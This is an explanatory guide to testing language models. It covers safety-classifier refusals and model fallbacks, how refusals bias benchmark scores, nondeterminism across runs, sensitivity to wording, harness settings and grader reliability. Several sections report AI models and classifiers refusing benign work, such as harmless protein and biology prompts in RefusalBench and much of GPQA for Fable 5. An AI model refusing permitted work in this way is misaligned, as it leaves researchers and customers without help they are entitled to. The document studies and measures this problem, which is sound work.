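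A refusal by the model and a block by a classifier both leave the tester without an answer to grade, but the block is less informative because it doesn't show how the model would have responded. The two can look the same to the tester. For example, when Claude Opus 4.7 refused many of Arize's harmless keyword prompts, either the model or a classifier could have been responsible.

*Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) reports that both produce the stop reason "refusal" in Anthropic's Claude API, the interface through which software sends prompts to Claude. A second field gives the type of classifier that fired, though it can be empty. The response also counts as successful, so software that checks only for technical errors won't detect the refusal.

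For a short time, a safeguard could also make a model less effective without telling the user. This was worse for testers, because anyone who triggered it would have recorded an ordinary error. Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026 with such a safeguard for requests about developing frontier language models, as the programmer Simon Willison reported on his blog. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible. According to the changelog of Anthropic's system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks, these requests now go to an Opus model instead.

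### What the classifiers flag

An answer supplied by a different model after a classifier has flagged the prompt is called a fallback. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* also cover the newer Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. These models currently respond as follows:

| Flagged subject | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
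|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Biology with possible harmful uses, including virology, toxicology and molecular design | Opus 5 answers | Opus 5 answers |
| Some work on developing frontier language models | An Opus model answers | Opus 5 answers |
| Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | May fall back in the apps, but the API recommends no substitute | Blocked outright |

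Anthropic's apps switch models automatically unless the user turns this off. They show a notice, label which model answered, and continue the conversation with the substitute. The API returns a refusal unless the developer has set up a fallback.

The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web search results, stored memory and material from connected services, so one passage in a long bundle of documents can get a harmless prompt flagged. *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong*, a blog post by the biology software company LatchBio, reports refusals on benign tasks as well as dangerous ones. On most of the company's benchmarks, more than half of the refusals came after the model had started the analysis, and in 40 percent of those cases it had opened a file in a common format for biological data. This is consistent with the data setting off the classifier, but doesn't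 prove it.

Some false alarms are intentional. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the company blocks even though it knows they are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. The margin for Fable 5 was much larger than for any earlier model. Anthropic also warned that a new cybersecurity classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

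Fable 5's safeguards blocked nearly every biology query at launch. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a retrained classifier on 7 August. The company had rewritten the rules for what the classifier should allow, describing harmless uses in more detail. In its own tests, the new classifier reduced biology fallbacks by about 85 percent. Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology should now get through much more often, but professional work in areas such as virology still triggers fallbacks. The 85 percent reduction is relative to a classifier that blocked almost everything, so it doesn't show how often the new classifier flags harmless questions.

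Anthropic's billing rules hint at where false positives remain most common. *Refusals and fallback* says the company charges for prompts blocked before any output only in categories where it measures few false positives. As of September 2026, these were biology, frontier model development and reasoning extraction. Cybersecurity isn't among them, so a harmless prompt about computer security may now be more likely to be blocked by mistake than one about everyday biology.

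### The scores of Claude Fable 5

Claude Fable 5 made refusals a practical problem for the companies that test models. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, published in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *The Batch*, described the difficulties.

Artificial Analysis (2026) tested the model with Opus 4.8 as its fallback and counted the fallback's answers towards the score. Opus 4.8 answered about 8 percent of the tasks in the Intelligence Index, mostly science questions, but only 2 percent in a separate test of realistic work tasks. Anthropic had said that fallback occurred in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, which is compatible with both figures because a benchmark can contain far more science than ordinary use does.

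Fable 5.1 seems to fall back less, but the numbers aren't directly comparable. In September, Artificial Analysis reported that fallback models had written about 4 percent of the output tokens. That figure is a share of the text rather than the tasks, and the test used newer fallback rules.

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* also reports many refusals, especially on biology and cybersecurity, and uses Opus 4.8 as the fallback. In its results on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 ranked second with 93.18 percent when the fallback was used and 94th with 55.56 percent when refusals counted as failures, according to *The Batch*.

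If both scores come from the same answers, Fable 5 refused between 37.62 and 44.44 percent of the questions. The lower bound is the difference between the scores, which must come from questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly after Fable 5 refused. The upper bound adds the 6.82 percent of questions answered wrongly, in case all of those answers also came from Opus 4.8. Fable 5's accuracy on the questions it answered was therefore between 89 and 100 percent.

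The score of 55.56 mostly reflects how often the classifiers fired, and another model supplied about two-fifths of the correct answers counted in the score of 93.18, so neither published score measures Fable 5's knowledge of science.

An average over many subjects can hide the effect of refusals. Vals AI's overall index for Fable 5 fell only from 75.14 to 74.92 percent when refusals were counted as failures, because few of its tasks were in the flagged subjects.

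### Three ways to score a refusal

A tester can count a refused task as a failure, leave it out, or accept the substitute's answer. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives enough detail to compare all three on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line. Fallback models helped with 23 of 267 tasks. The score was 85.02 percent with their help and 79.03 percent with those 23 tasks counted as failures, which corresponds to 227 and 211 passes. The third score follows from these numbers:

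| Treatment of the 23 tasks | Tasks passed | Score | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the substitute's work | 227 of 267 | 85.0% | How well does the whole system do, including its fallbacks? |
| Count as failures | 211 of 267 | 79.0% | How often does a customer without a fallback get a correct result? |
| Leave out | 211 of 244 | 86.5% | How accurate is the model on the tasks it completes alone? |

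Someone choosing a service for customers will probably want the first or second score, depending on whether the service will have a fallback. The third suits an error test best, because it leaves out both the classifiers' decisions and the substitute's answers. But it covers only some of the tasks, and those may not be typical.

Suppose a test has 80 ordinary questions and 20 hard ones. If it answered them all, Model A would get 90 percent of the ordinary questions and 50 percent of the hard ones right, for an overall score of 82 percent. But its classifier blocks all the hard questions, so leaving out refusals raises its score to 90 percent. Model B answers everything and gets 92 percent of the ordinary questions and 60 percent of the hard ones right, for an overall score of 85.6 percent. B therefore appears worse than A, even though it is better on both kinds of question.

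The size of the bias depends on how closely refusals track difficulty. If *a* is a model's chance of answering a question correctly when nothing blocks it, and *r* is the chance of a refusal, with averages $\bar a$ and $\bar r$ over the test, then the expected score after exclusion is approximately

$$\bar a - \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(a, r)}{1 - \bar r}$$

When refusals fall mainly on hard questions, the covariance is negative and excluding refusals raises the score. For model A, the covariance is −0.064. Dividing it by 0.8 gives −0.08, and subtracting that adds 8 points to the true score of 82. If refusals were unrelated to difficulty, excluding them would cause no bias on average, though having fewer questions would make the score less precise.

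Comparing models only on the questions they all answer removes the unfairness. On the 80 questions that both models answer, B scores 92 and A scores 90. The result applies only to that type of question, so the tester should also report how many questions were excluded and what they were about.

When a model refuses some questions, another model's score on the rest can help show whether they are easier than average. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks, Fable 5 refused about 35 percent of the tasks, according to *The Batch*. GPT-5.5 passed 23.8 percent of the tasks that Fable 5 had completed alone and 24.0 percent of the full set. The two sets were therefore about equally hard, at least for GPT-5.5, so it is reasonably fair to compare GPT-5.5's score with the 22.8 percent that Fable 5 passed of the tasks it completed alone.

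Where Opus 4.8 took over, the pass rate was 17.6 percent. (The published overall rate is 22.0 percent, but these figures give about 21 percent with 35 percent of tasks diverted, so the numbers may refer to slightly different sets of tasks.) The lower rate alone doesn't show whether the diverted tasks were harder for Claude models or Opus 4.8 was weaker. GPT-5.5's steady score suggests that Opus 4.8 was weaker, as does Opus 4.8's pass rate of only 15.8 percent on the tasks that Fable 5 had completed alone.

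None of the three methods keeps a score valid after the classifiers change. A June result for Fable 5 on biology questions reflects a filter that Anthropic replaced in August. The update reached Anthropic's own services before it reached the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so the same prompt could be handled differently on different platforms on the same day. Testers should record the date and platform as well as the model's name.

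### Refusals on biology prompts

Models other than Claude also refuse legitimate work. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models in May 2026 for *RefusalBench: Why Refusal Rate Misranks Frontier LLMs on Biological Research Prompts*. A different benchmark, also called RefusalBench, alters documents to test abstention. The paper is a preprint, and all the researchers work for the company Applied Scientific Intelligence.

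The benchmark has 141 prompts about protein research, arranged in 47 sets of three. Each set poses the same task for three proteins: a human protein with no safety concerns, one from a more dangerous organism, and one with recognised potential for misuse. Weidener and colleagues call these levels benign, borderline and dual-use. If a model refuses the dual-use version but answers the benign one, the type of task can't explain the difference.

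Every model received each prompt five times with the same short system prompt. Three judge models from other companies classified the answers. The table shows refusal rates in percent for seven of the models. The last column gives Youden's *J*, the refusal rate on dual-use prompts minus the rate on benign ones, as a fraction.

| Model | All prompts | Benign | Dual-use | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
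| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6 | 91.5 | 95.3 | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9 | 76.6 | 100 | 0.234 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0 | 33.3 | 100 | 0.667 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8 | 57.9 | 87.7 | 0.298 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3 | 3.0 | 81.7 | 0.787 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.8 | 3.8 | 17.0 | 0.132 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.004 |

Kimi K2.6 refused almost every prompt, harmless or not, so a ranking by overall refusal rate would make it look the safest. Grok 4.20 was the best at telling the levels apart but came seventh of the 19 models in that ranking. The overall rate rose by 16 points from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7. Opus 4.6 had already refused every dual-use prompt, so the increase came almost entirely from benign prompts, with a small rise on borderline ones.

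The overall refusal rate is also a poor guide to false refusals, which matter most for an error test. Claude Opus 4.6 refused more often overall than GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.5 refused far more of the benign prompts.

*J* counts every refusal of a dual-use prompt as correct, even though these prompts describe legitimate research and no expert judged whether each one deserved a refusal. *J* also depends on which prompts count as dangerous. Weidener and colleagues wrote 15 further prompts that any well-designed model should refuse, and kept the text private. Gemini 3.1 Pro's *J* rises from 0.132 to 0.922 if these prompts replace the dual-use ones.

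The definition of a refusal changes within the paper. In the methods section it includes explicit refusals and empty or off-topic answers, but in the main results it includes explicit refusals and deflections. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on dual-use prompts is 9 percent under the first definition and 17 percent under the second. Neither definition covers the model's most common response, which was to do part of the task and add warnings, as it did on 64 percent of these prompts. A grader who notices only that a section is missing from such an answer could easily mistake a partial refusal for an oversight.

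Classifiers probably caused many of the Claude refusals. The judges attributed 99.8 percent of these refusals to a safety policy, and Weidener and colleagues take this as a sign that the refusals follow a few standard templates. They therefore treat their figures as measurements of Anthropic's whole service, not just the models. The figures predate Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 and the August classifier.

### Keeping refusals out of an error test

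The simplest precaution is to choose a subject far from biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and the engineering of AI models. A problem about club rules, delivery schedules or library fines can be just as hard as one about enzymes. Fable 5 refused about two-fifths of the questions on GPQA Diamond, but used a fallback on only 2 percent of Artificial Analysis's realistic work tasks. Even harmless prompts can be refused if their subject is close to a flagged one. In RefusalBench, the four Claude models refused 84 percent of enzyme design prompts about harmless human proteins and 10 percent of those about predicting a protein's structure.

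Classifiers also scan the enclosed documents, so the tester should check each one, including the distractors, for material that might trigger a classifier. The gardening club's newsletter might contain a recipe for weedkiller, an article on a plant virus or a warning about stolen passwords. These are irrelevant to the member's refund, so the tester can replace them with articles about compost. If the model has web search or memory, material the tester didn't choose can also trigger a classifier, so it is best to switch both off when testing with supplied documents.

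The task should be worded plainly. Weidener and colleagues cite two earlier benchmarks as evidence that wording matters. In XSTest, models refused clearly safe requests that superficially resembled unsafe ones, and in SORRY-Bench, changes in phrasing and formatting substantially altered refusal rates. "List the contradictions between these documents" is better than "attack these documents", and also clearer.

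Testers need to take the same care with the system prompt. In a smaller experiment, Weidener and colleagues gave five models four different system prompts. The refusal rates of the two Claude models varied by at most 7 percentage points across the prompts. Those of the other three models varied by 27 to 87 points, mostly because of one prompt with an instruction to refuse when in doubt. An error test should leave such instructions out unless the tester is examining an application that uses them.

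If a harmless prompt still gets flagged, it makes more sense to change its subject than to keep rewording it, because repeated rewording to get it through would turn the exercise into a test of the classifier. The same rules and documents can usually be moved to another setting, with a new reference answer wherever the facts have changed.

A tester who wants to see how the model reached its answer should ask for a short justification instead of its hidden reasoning. Anthropic lists common requests that can lead to a "reasoning extraction" refusal, including a scratchpad that the model must fill in before answering, a "reasoning" field in structured output, and a request for its full reasoning word for word. These are easy to add by accident because graders want to see the working. Anthropic says testers can still ask the model to explain its answer briefly, cite its evidence or sum up what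 it did.

The gardener's prompt already requires the end date, the charge and the refund, so it only needs an added request for the rule that supports each one.

Finally, the tester should log which model gave each answer. When testing one particular model, it is best to disable fallback so that a blocked prompt shows up as a refusal. In Anthropic's apps, this means turning off automatic switching.

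If a fallback model is enabled, the model named in the request may not have written the answer. The API response identifies the model that did and records each attempt, but in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the evaluators of Fable 5 had to search a separate log to find the switch between models. One answer can also contain text from two models, because when a classifier interrupts an answer while it is streaming, the fallback model continues from the text already written.

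The API also stores, for about an hour, which model took over a conversation, and can send later requests in that conversation straight to the substitute. It identifies a conversation by its opening text, so a repeated test prompt might match an earlier conversation and not reach the target model. Switching fallback off also prevents this.

Testing software can also hide refusals. *Fallbacks*, from the UK AI Security Institute, documents how the institute's evaluation tool, Inspect, handles them. By default, Inspect still sends a refused task to the grader, where it typically scores zero and looks like a real failure. One option makes Inspect report an error when the model refuses, and another records refusals in the log.

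The report can then list refusals separately. Suppose a model receives 60 harmless prompts, refuses three and meets every criterion on 41. The tester should report all three numbers so that readers can calculate the strict pass rate as 68 percent of all prompts or 72 percent of those answered. Abstentions count as answers, because a model that says a letter has no date has attempted the task.

A test that avoids certain subjects doesn't measure how well a model handles them. A model that reads a gardening club's rules perfectly may still misread a laboratory procedure or a security policy. If those subjects matter, the tester can send harmless prompts about them directly to a model that answers them, such as Opus 5 for some biology, and report the results under that model's name. Organisations doing legitimate life-science research can also apply to Anthropic for verified access with less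 restrictive safeguards, but results from that version would not describe the one available to the public.

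## Repeated runs, rewording and unequal settings

Even when the target model writes every answer itself, the same prompt can pass on one run and fail on the next. A small change in the wording or settings can also change the result. A tester needs a rough idea of how large these effects are before attributing a failure to the model's abilities.

### Why one prompt gives different answers

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score $z_i$. The software turns the scores into probabilities and then draws a token at random:

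$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

*T* is the temperature. Lowering it shifts probability towards the most likely tokens, and at zero the software takes the token with the highest score. Suppose the model has written "Her notice ends on" and gives the correct next token, "2", a probability of 55 percent and "3" 45 percent. At a temperature of 1, it will write the wrong date in about 45 of 100 runs. At zero, it should write "2 April" every time.

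In practice, answers can vary even at temperature zero, because the model's scores for possible next tokens change slightly between runs. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* includes a simple example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

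The lab attributes the varying order to batching. A server handles several users' requests together, and the number of requests in the batch affects how it divides up the sums. A model's scores for one prompt therefore depend slightly on how busy the server is. Many people assume that the order varies because a graphics processor does many calculations at once and they finish unpredictably, but when the lab ran the same large multiplication 1,000 times on such a processor, it got exactly the same result each time.

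The lab sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All the answers had the same first 102 tokens. After that, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the lab changed the software so that the batch size no longer affected the sums, all 1,000 answers were identical.

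In a speed test, a smaller model using the lab's best version of that fix took 42 seconds to do work that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option in SGLang, a program for running language models. People who run their own models can use such options, but users of a commercial service usually can't.

Eighty answers can differ in wording and still get the same grade. For example, both versions of the birthplace are right because Queens is part of New York City. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, graded repeated runs at temperature zero and found that two runs differed in correctness in only 0.2 to 4.9 percent of cases.

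### Where small shifts matter

In *Beyond Reproducibility* (January 2026), Fu, Martínez and colleagues ran four open models (8 to 12 billion parameters) 50 times per configuration, varying the number of other prompts run alongside. They compared the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each step, up to the point where the answers diverged.

About 90 percent of these probabilities moved by less than 0.01 percent, and only about 1 percent moved by as much as 5 percent. Most of the probabilities were already close to zero. The larger shifts were in tokens with probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9. The shifts grew with the batch size. The pattern was much the same for all four models and on Nvidia and Huawei processors.

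When the choice is between two tokens and the leading one has probability *p*, a small change in the gap between their scores changes *p* by about *p*(1 − *p*) times that amount. This factor is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when *p* is 0.99, so the same rounding difference changes the probability about 25 times as much when the tokens are tied as when one is almost certain.

Long answers are more likely to differ between runs because they contain more points where two or more tokens are almost equally likely, and one different token can change everything after it. An answer that works out the notice, the charge and the refund has more places to diverge than one that gives only a date.

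Fu and colleagues also expect these shifts to have a substantial effect at ordinary temperatures, but I doubt a tester would notice. If a busy server raises the probability of "3" from 45 to 47 percent, random sampling still accounts for nearly all the variation between runs. Fu and colleagues measured probabilities rather than whether answers were correct, and they tested only small models on single processors.

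Setting the temperature to zero isn't a good solution. In the gardener's case, it would hide an error that users at a temperature of 1 would see almost half the time. If "3" had the higher score, a temperature of zero would make an occasional error look permanent.

Testing at temperature zero can also make an average score less precise. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites an argument by Miller about true-or-false questions. Suppose a model's chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. If the tester averages many runs of each question, the variance between questions is 1/12. At temperature zero, every chance above a half becomes 1 and every chance below it becomes 0, so the variance rises to 1/4, and more runs can't reduce it. It is usually better to test at the temperature that real users get and to run each prompt several times.

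### How many runs are enough

Ten runs give only a rough estimate of how often a model fails. If it fails in a share $\hat p$ of *n* runs, the Wilson interval gives a plausible range for the true rate:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For a 95 percent interval, *z* is 1.96, and three failures in ten runs are compatible with a true failure rate from 11 to 60 percent.

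If the model passes every run, the useful number is the highest failure rate that is reasonably consistent with that result. A model with failure rate *p* passes *n* times in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this probability to 5 percent gives an upper bound on *p* of $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$. For ten runs the bound is 26 percent, so ten passes in a row don't rule out a model that fails one time in four.

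| Runs | Plausible failure rate if 30 percent of runs fail | Upper bound if no run fails |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 to 60% | 26% |
| 20 | 15 to 52% | 14% |
| 50 | 19 to 44% | 6% |
| 100 | 22 to 40% | 3% |

Comparing two models requires even more runs. Suppose one model fails three of its ten runs and the other fails none. If the models were equally good, three failures among the 20 runs would all fall on the same model about 21 percent of the time, so this result is weak evidence of a difference. Eight failures against none would be very strong evidence.

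These calculations assume that the runs are independent and that the failure rate is constant. Runs are not independent if the service returns a saved answer, so the tester should switch off this kind of caching where possible.

### Ten runs are not ten prompts

Repeating one prompt shows how often the model fails on that prompt, but says little about similar ones. If a tester writes 20 prompts and runs each ten times, the 200 answers contain less information than 200 answers to different prompts. Didenko and colleagues give a standard formula from survey research, due to Kish, for how much larger the variance of the average becomes:

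$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + \rho(n-1)$$

Here *n* is the number of runs per prompt and *ρ* measures how similar the results for one prompt are. In the earlier example, where a model failed 60 percent of the time on 40 hard prompts and 10 percent of the time on 160 easy ones, *ρ* is 0.25. With ten runs on each of 20 prompts, the factor is 3.25, so the 200 answers give about as much information as 62 answers to different prompts. Even with unlimited runs, those 20 prompts would never give more information than 80 answers to different prompts.

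The tester should therefore average the runs of each prompt, then calculate the uncertainty from those averages. To estimate how often a model makes a certain type of error, it is better to write more prompts than to keep rerunning the same ones.

Different prompts can also be too similar to count as independent tests. Kutomanov cites Miller's finding that when several questions concern the same text, the correct standard error can be about three times as large as one calculated as if the questions were unrelated. For example, thirty questions about one gardening club's rules might all depend on the same ambiguous sentence.

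### Rewording the prompt

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, tested how well models cope with close variants of the same task. They took the 541 prompts of IFEval, the benchmark of simple format constraints, and had a language model write nine variants of each:

- Three rephrased the prompt without changing its meaning.
- Three added another constraint, which the grader ignored.
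- Three changed a constraint or the task. For example, "at least 400 words" became "around 450 words".

A model passed a group only if it passed every version in it. The table shows results in percent for four of the 46 models. The middle columns cover the original and three variants, and the last covers all ten versions.

| Model | Original | Rephrased | Added constraint | Changed constraint or task | All ten |
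|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9 | 90.4 | 86.5 | 88.7 | 78.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1 | 88.9 | 80.0 | 80.6 | 71.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6 | 48.4 | 41.0 | 37.8 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 58.0 | 41.4 | 33.3 | 34.2 | 22.2 |

Dong and colleagues report these results as a fall of 18.3 percent for GPT-5 and 61.8 percent for Qwen3 0.6B. Both figures are relative to the original score, and both compare passing one prompt with passing all ten. That is a much stricter test, so the drop doesn't show that the new versions were harder on average. If GPT-5 failed independently on 4.1 percent of all versions, it would pass all ten only 66 percent of the time. It actually scored 78.4, which shows that its failures cluster in the same tasks.

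Many of the variants also do more than reword the prompt. Asking for around 450 words instead of at least 400, for example, makes the task harder because an answer can now be too long. The rephrased prompts are the fairest test of wording, and they had the smallest effect on most models.

### Is the grader at fault?

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the apparent sensitivity to wording comes from crude grading. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. The templates varied the instructions and answer format but kept the questions the same.

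On a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy had a standard deviation of 28 percentage points across prompt templates when it was scored by the probabilities it assigned to the answer options, a common automatic method. When a judge model instead checked whether the written answers meant the same as the reference, the standard deviation fell to half a point. The ranking of the four open models also became much more stable. A strict scoring program can also make scores vary between templates if it accepts "2 April" but rejects "April 2nd".

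On maths questions, where a program could recognise equivalent expressions, the program's results were about as stable as the judge model's.

However, Hua and colleagues' human grading doesn't fully support their conclusion that wording barely matters. People graded answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates, using one model per benchmark. The verdict was the same under every template for 73 percent of the questions overall, but for only 52 percent of those on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test. A model's average score can hide these changes, because answers that become wrong can offset answers that become right.

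### Wording compared with chance

A changed verdict could also come from random variation, so a good test has to compare new wordings with repeated runs of the old one. Faghih and colleagues did this in their October 2026 paper. They tested four models on three benchmarks, for 12 combinations in all. They wrote each question in seven equivalent versions and ran each version five times at a temperature of 0.7.

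In 11 of the 12 combinations, answers to different wordings disagreed in correctness more often than repeated answers to the same wording. In the twelfth, the model got only about 1 percent of the questions right. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, Qwen3 8B's answers disagreed 6.6 percent of the time between two runs of one wording and 17.2 percent of the time between two different wordings. Crude answer matching probably doesn't explain these differences, since several judge models graded the open-ended answers and software compared maths answers by value.

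Faghih and colleagues define a question's accessibility, *A*, as the share of equivalent wordings that the model answers correctly. The chance of at least one success in *k* different wordings, and the chance of succeeding on all of them, are then

$$\text{at least one} = \mathbb{E}\left[1-(1-A)^k\right] \qquad \text{all} = \mathbb{E}\left[A^k\right]$$

where the averages run over the questions. Suppose model X answers 60 percent of questions correctly in any wording and never gets the others right. Model Y gets every question right in 60 percent of wordings. Both score 60 percent on average. But with five wordings, X succeeds at least once on 60 percent of questions and Y on 99 percent, while X succeeds all five times on 60 percent and Y on only 8 percent. Y is better for someone who can check the answer and try again, but X is better for someone who can't.

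Real models show a weaker form of this difference. Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B had almost the same average on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. But Llama 3 8B was 10.0 points more likely to get all five wordings of a question right and 9.3 points less likely to get at least one right.

One wording can also misrepresent how a model handles a question. For the median model, the benchmark's own wording gave the opposite result from most equivalent wordings on 15.3 percent of TruthfulQA questions and 11.3 percent of MMLU questions. A tester who found an error using the benchmark's wording of such a question could easily conclude that the model can't answer it, even though the model answers most equivalent wordings correctly.

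With a budget of 20 runs, four wordings with five runs each are therefore more informative than 20 runs of one wording. For the gardener's letter, the tester could ask when her notice "ends", "runs out" or "expires". Asking for her "first day without a plot" wouldn't be equivalent, because the correct answer would change to 3 April. Two failures out of five on one wording and none on another could be chance. If the model fails all five runs of one wording and passes all 15 runs of the others, the wording almost certainly matters.

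### Same model, different software

Large differences in scores can also come from the harness, the software that sends the prompt, supplies any tools, manages the conversation and collects the answer. For example, a model might score 60 percent on a harness that treats all providers alike and 95 percent on one with features designed by the model's own developer.

The model is the same in both cases, so the 35-point gap isn't an improvement in the model. The 95 is relevant to someone who will use those features, but comparing it with another model's standard score would mix differences between the models with the effect of the software. The lower score is the one to use for that comparison.

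A single-turn test depends less on the harness, but a limit on output length or time can still determine the result. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, sent one prompt to 11 models with different limits on output length. With a limit of 1,500 tokens, eight models reached the limit and returned output the software couldn't read. With 8,000 tokens, all 11 returned a valid answer. One took 77.7 seconds, so Sarkar's usual software, which timed out after 60 seconds, would have recorded a failed connection. Sarkar had earlier described models from two companies as inaccessible, and withdrew that claim after finding the time limit.

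### Settings to match

Reasoning effort is an obvious setting to match when comparing models. In Dong and colleagues' tests, more effort usually made models more consistent across close variants, especially GPT-5 mini, but made Qwen3 32B less consistent. Companies don't define effort levels the same way, so "high" on one model may mean far more reasoning than "high" on another. A fair comparison could use each model's default or highest setting and report the number of tokens used.

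System prompts and tool access should also match. A chat app may add hidden instructions, while the same model may receive none through an API. An instruction to "be concise" could make an answer leave out the gardener's charge. Memory can bring in facts from earlier chats, perhaps including the correct answer from a previous test.

Testers can easily overlook how an app handles uploaded files. It may pass the whole file to the model, cut it off at a maximum length, or search it and supply only the passages that seem relevant. If the model never received the page with the 2025 rules, its use of the 2023 rules isn't a reading error. Pasting the text into the message avoids most of these problems. If the test has to use an upload, the tester can ask for details from the beginning, middle and end of the file, each in a separate chat. Correct replies don't prove that the app supplied the whole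 file, but a wrong one suggests that some of it may be missing.

The model name shown on screen may not be the model that answered. Apart from safety fallbacks, some services automatically route easy-looking prompts to a faster model and others to a slower one. Choosing a specific model avoids this routing where the service allows it.

Providers can also update a model without changing its name. Sarkar points out that an outside tester could not tell such an update from random variation. If the tester runs model A on Monday and model B on Friday, an update in between could look like a difference between the two. Alternating between the models on the same day reduces this risk, and so does using a dated version where the provider offers one.

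### A ranking that didn't hold up

Sarkar's paper mainly audits his own small benchmark, which ranked eight open models by how consistently they turned a prompt into a list of its rules and conditions. Each model processed the same prompt two to five times, and the score was the number of items in both of two lists divided by the number in either. To test the ranking, Sarkar drew 10,000 random samples of the prompts and ranked the models again on each usable sample.

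| Model | Prompts | Average overlap | Samples in which it kept its rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.1 | 3 | 0.96 | 68% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 22 | 0.94 | 68% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 19 | 0.80 | 48% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 19 | 0.77 | 27% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20 | 0.76 | 47% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6 | 0.70 | 48% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 20 | 0.58 | 86% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 18 | 0.39 | 99% |

Only the bottom two places are fairly secure. The top model had results for just three prompts, so its lead over Gemma is almost no evidence that it is better. The last column is strict, because a model that moves by even one place counts as having lost its rank. Even so, a reader who saw only the first and third columns would be far too confident in the order.

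The ranking also depended on a choice that Sarkar hadn't recorded. Some prompts had results from more than one round of testing, and it would have been reasonable to keep either the round with the larger budget or the earliest one. Keeping the round with the larger budget gave perfectly consistent lists in 27.6 percent of model-prompt combinations. Keeping the earliest gave 20.5 percent and changed the scores of four of the eight models.

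A model can also be consistent but wrong, for example by always ending the gardener's notice on 3 April. Mistral Large 3 was slightly more consistent than Ministral 3 8B but found fewer of the marked items (84 percent, compared with 94 percent).

Sarkar checked seven claims and assumptions, and only the claim that gpt-oss-120b was the least consistent model held up well. One small study of an unusual task can't show how often other rankings would fail the same checks. But many informal comparisons use just as few prompts and never check whether a different sample would change the ranking.

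### What to record

By the August audit, the provider had withdrawn four of the eight models, so nobody could repeat the test on those four. Sarkar could still recheck most of the analysis because he had saved 293 raw outputs. A tester should save every answer in full, including failed runs, because nobody can find a grading mistake from a spreadsheet of passes and failures alone.

For the gardener's letter, the minimum record could look like this:

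| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Date and service | 5 October 2026, 14:00 to 14:40 UTC, through the developer's own API |
| Model | The full version name requested, and the name returned with each answer |
| Settings | Default temperature, high reasoning effort, at most 8,000 output tokens, time limit of five minutes |
| Extra features | Search, code, memory, caching and fallback all off |
| Instructions | The exact system prompt (here, none) and all four wordings of the user message |
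| Documents | The 2023 rules, the 2025 rules and the letter, pasted in full in that order |
| Runs | Five per wording, with the number of answers, refusals, time-outs and other errors |
| Answers | The full text of all 20, labelled by wording and run |
| Grading | The reference answer and rubric, when the tester fixed them, and who or what graded each answer |
| Choices | Any rule for excluding or combining runs, and the number of earlier drafts |

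Someone using a chat app won't be able to see every setting, and should write "unknown" for those instead of leaving them out.

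## Studies of the graders

Even a carefully recorded test can count a correct answer as a failure, because the grader can misjudge it. There are three kinds of grader. A program applies a fixed rule, such as counting words. A person reads the answer and marks it. A judge model is a language model that reads and marks answers as a person would, but costs much less.

### A program and a judge on the same answers

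To see whether a judge model could replace the program that checked their writing tasks, Harada and colleagues also had GPT-4o grade answers. The strict pass rates, in percent, were:

| Constraints in the prompt | Program | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57.4 | 81.5 |
| 10 | 21.3 | 65.7 |

If the program was right, at least two-thirds of the answers that GPT-4o passed at ten constraints had broken one.

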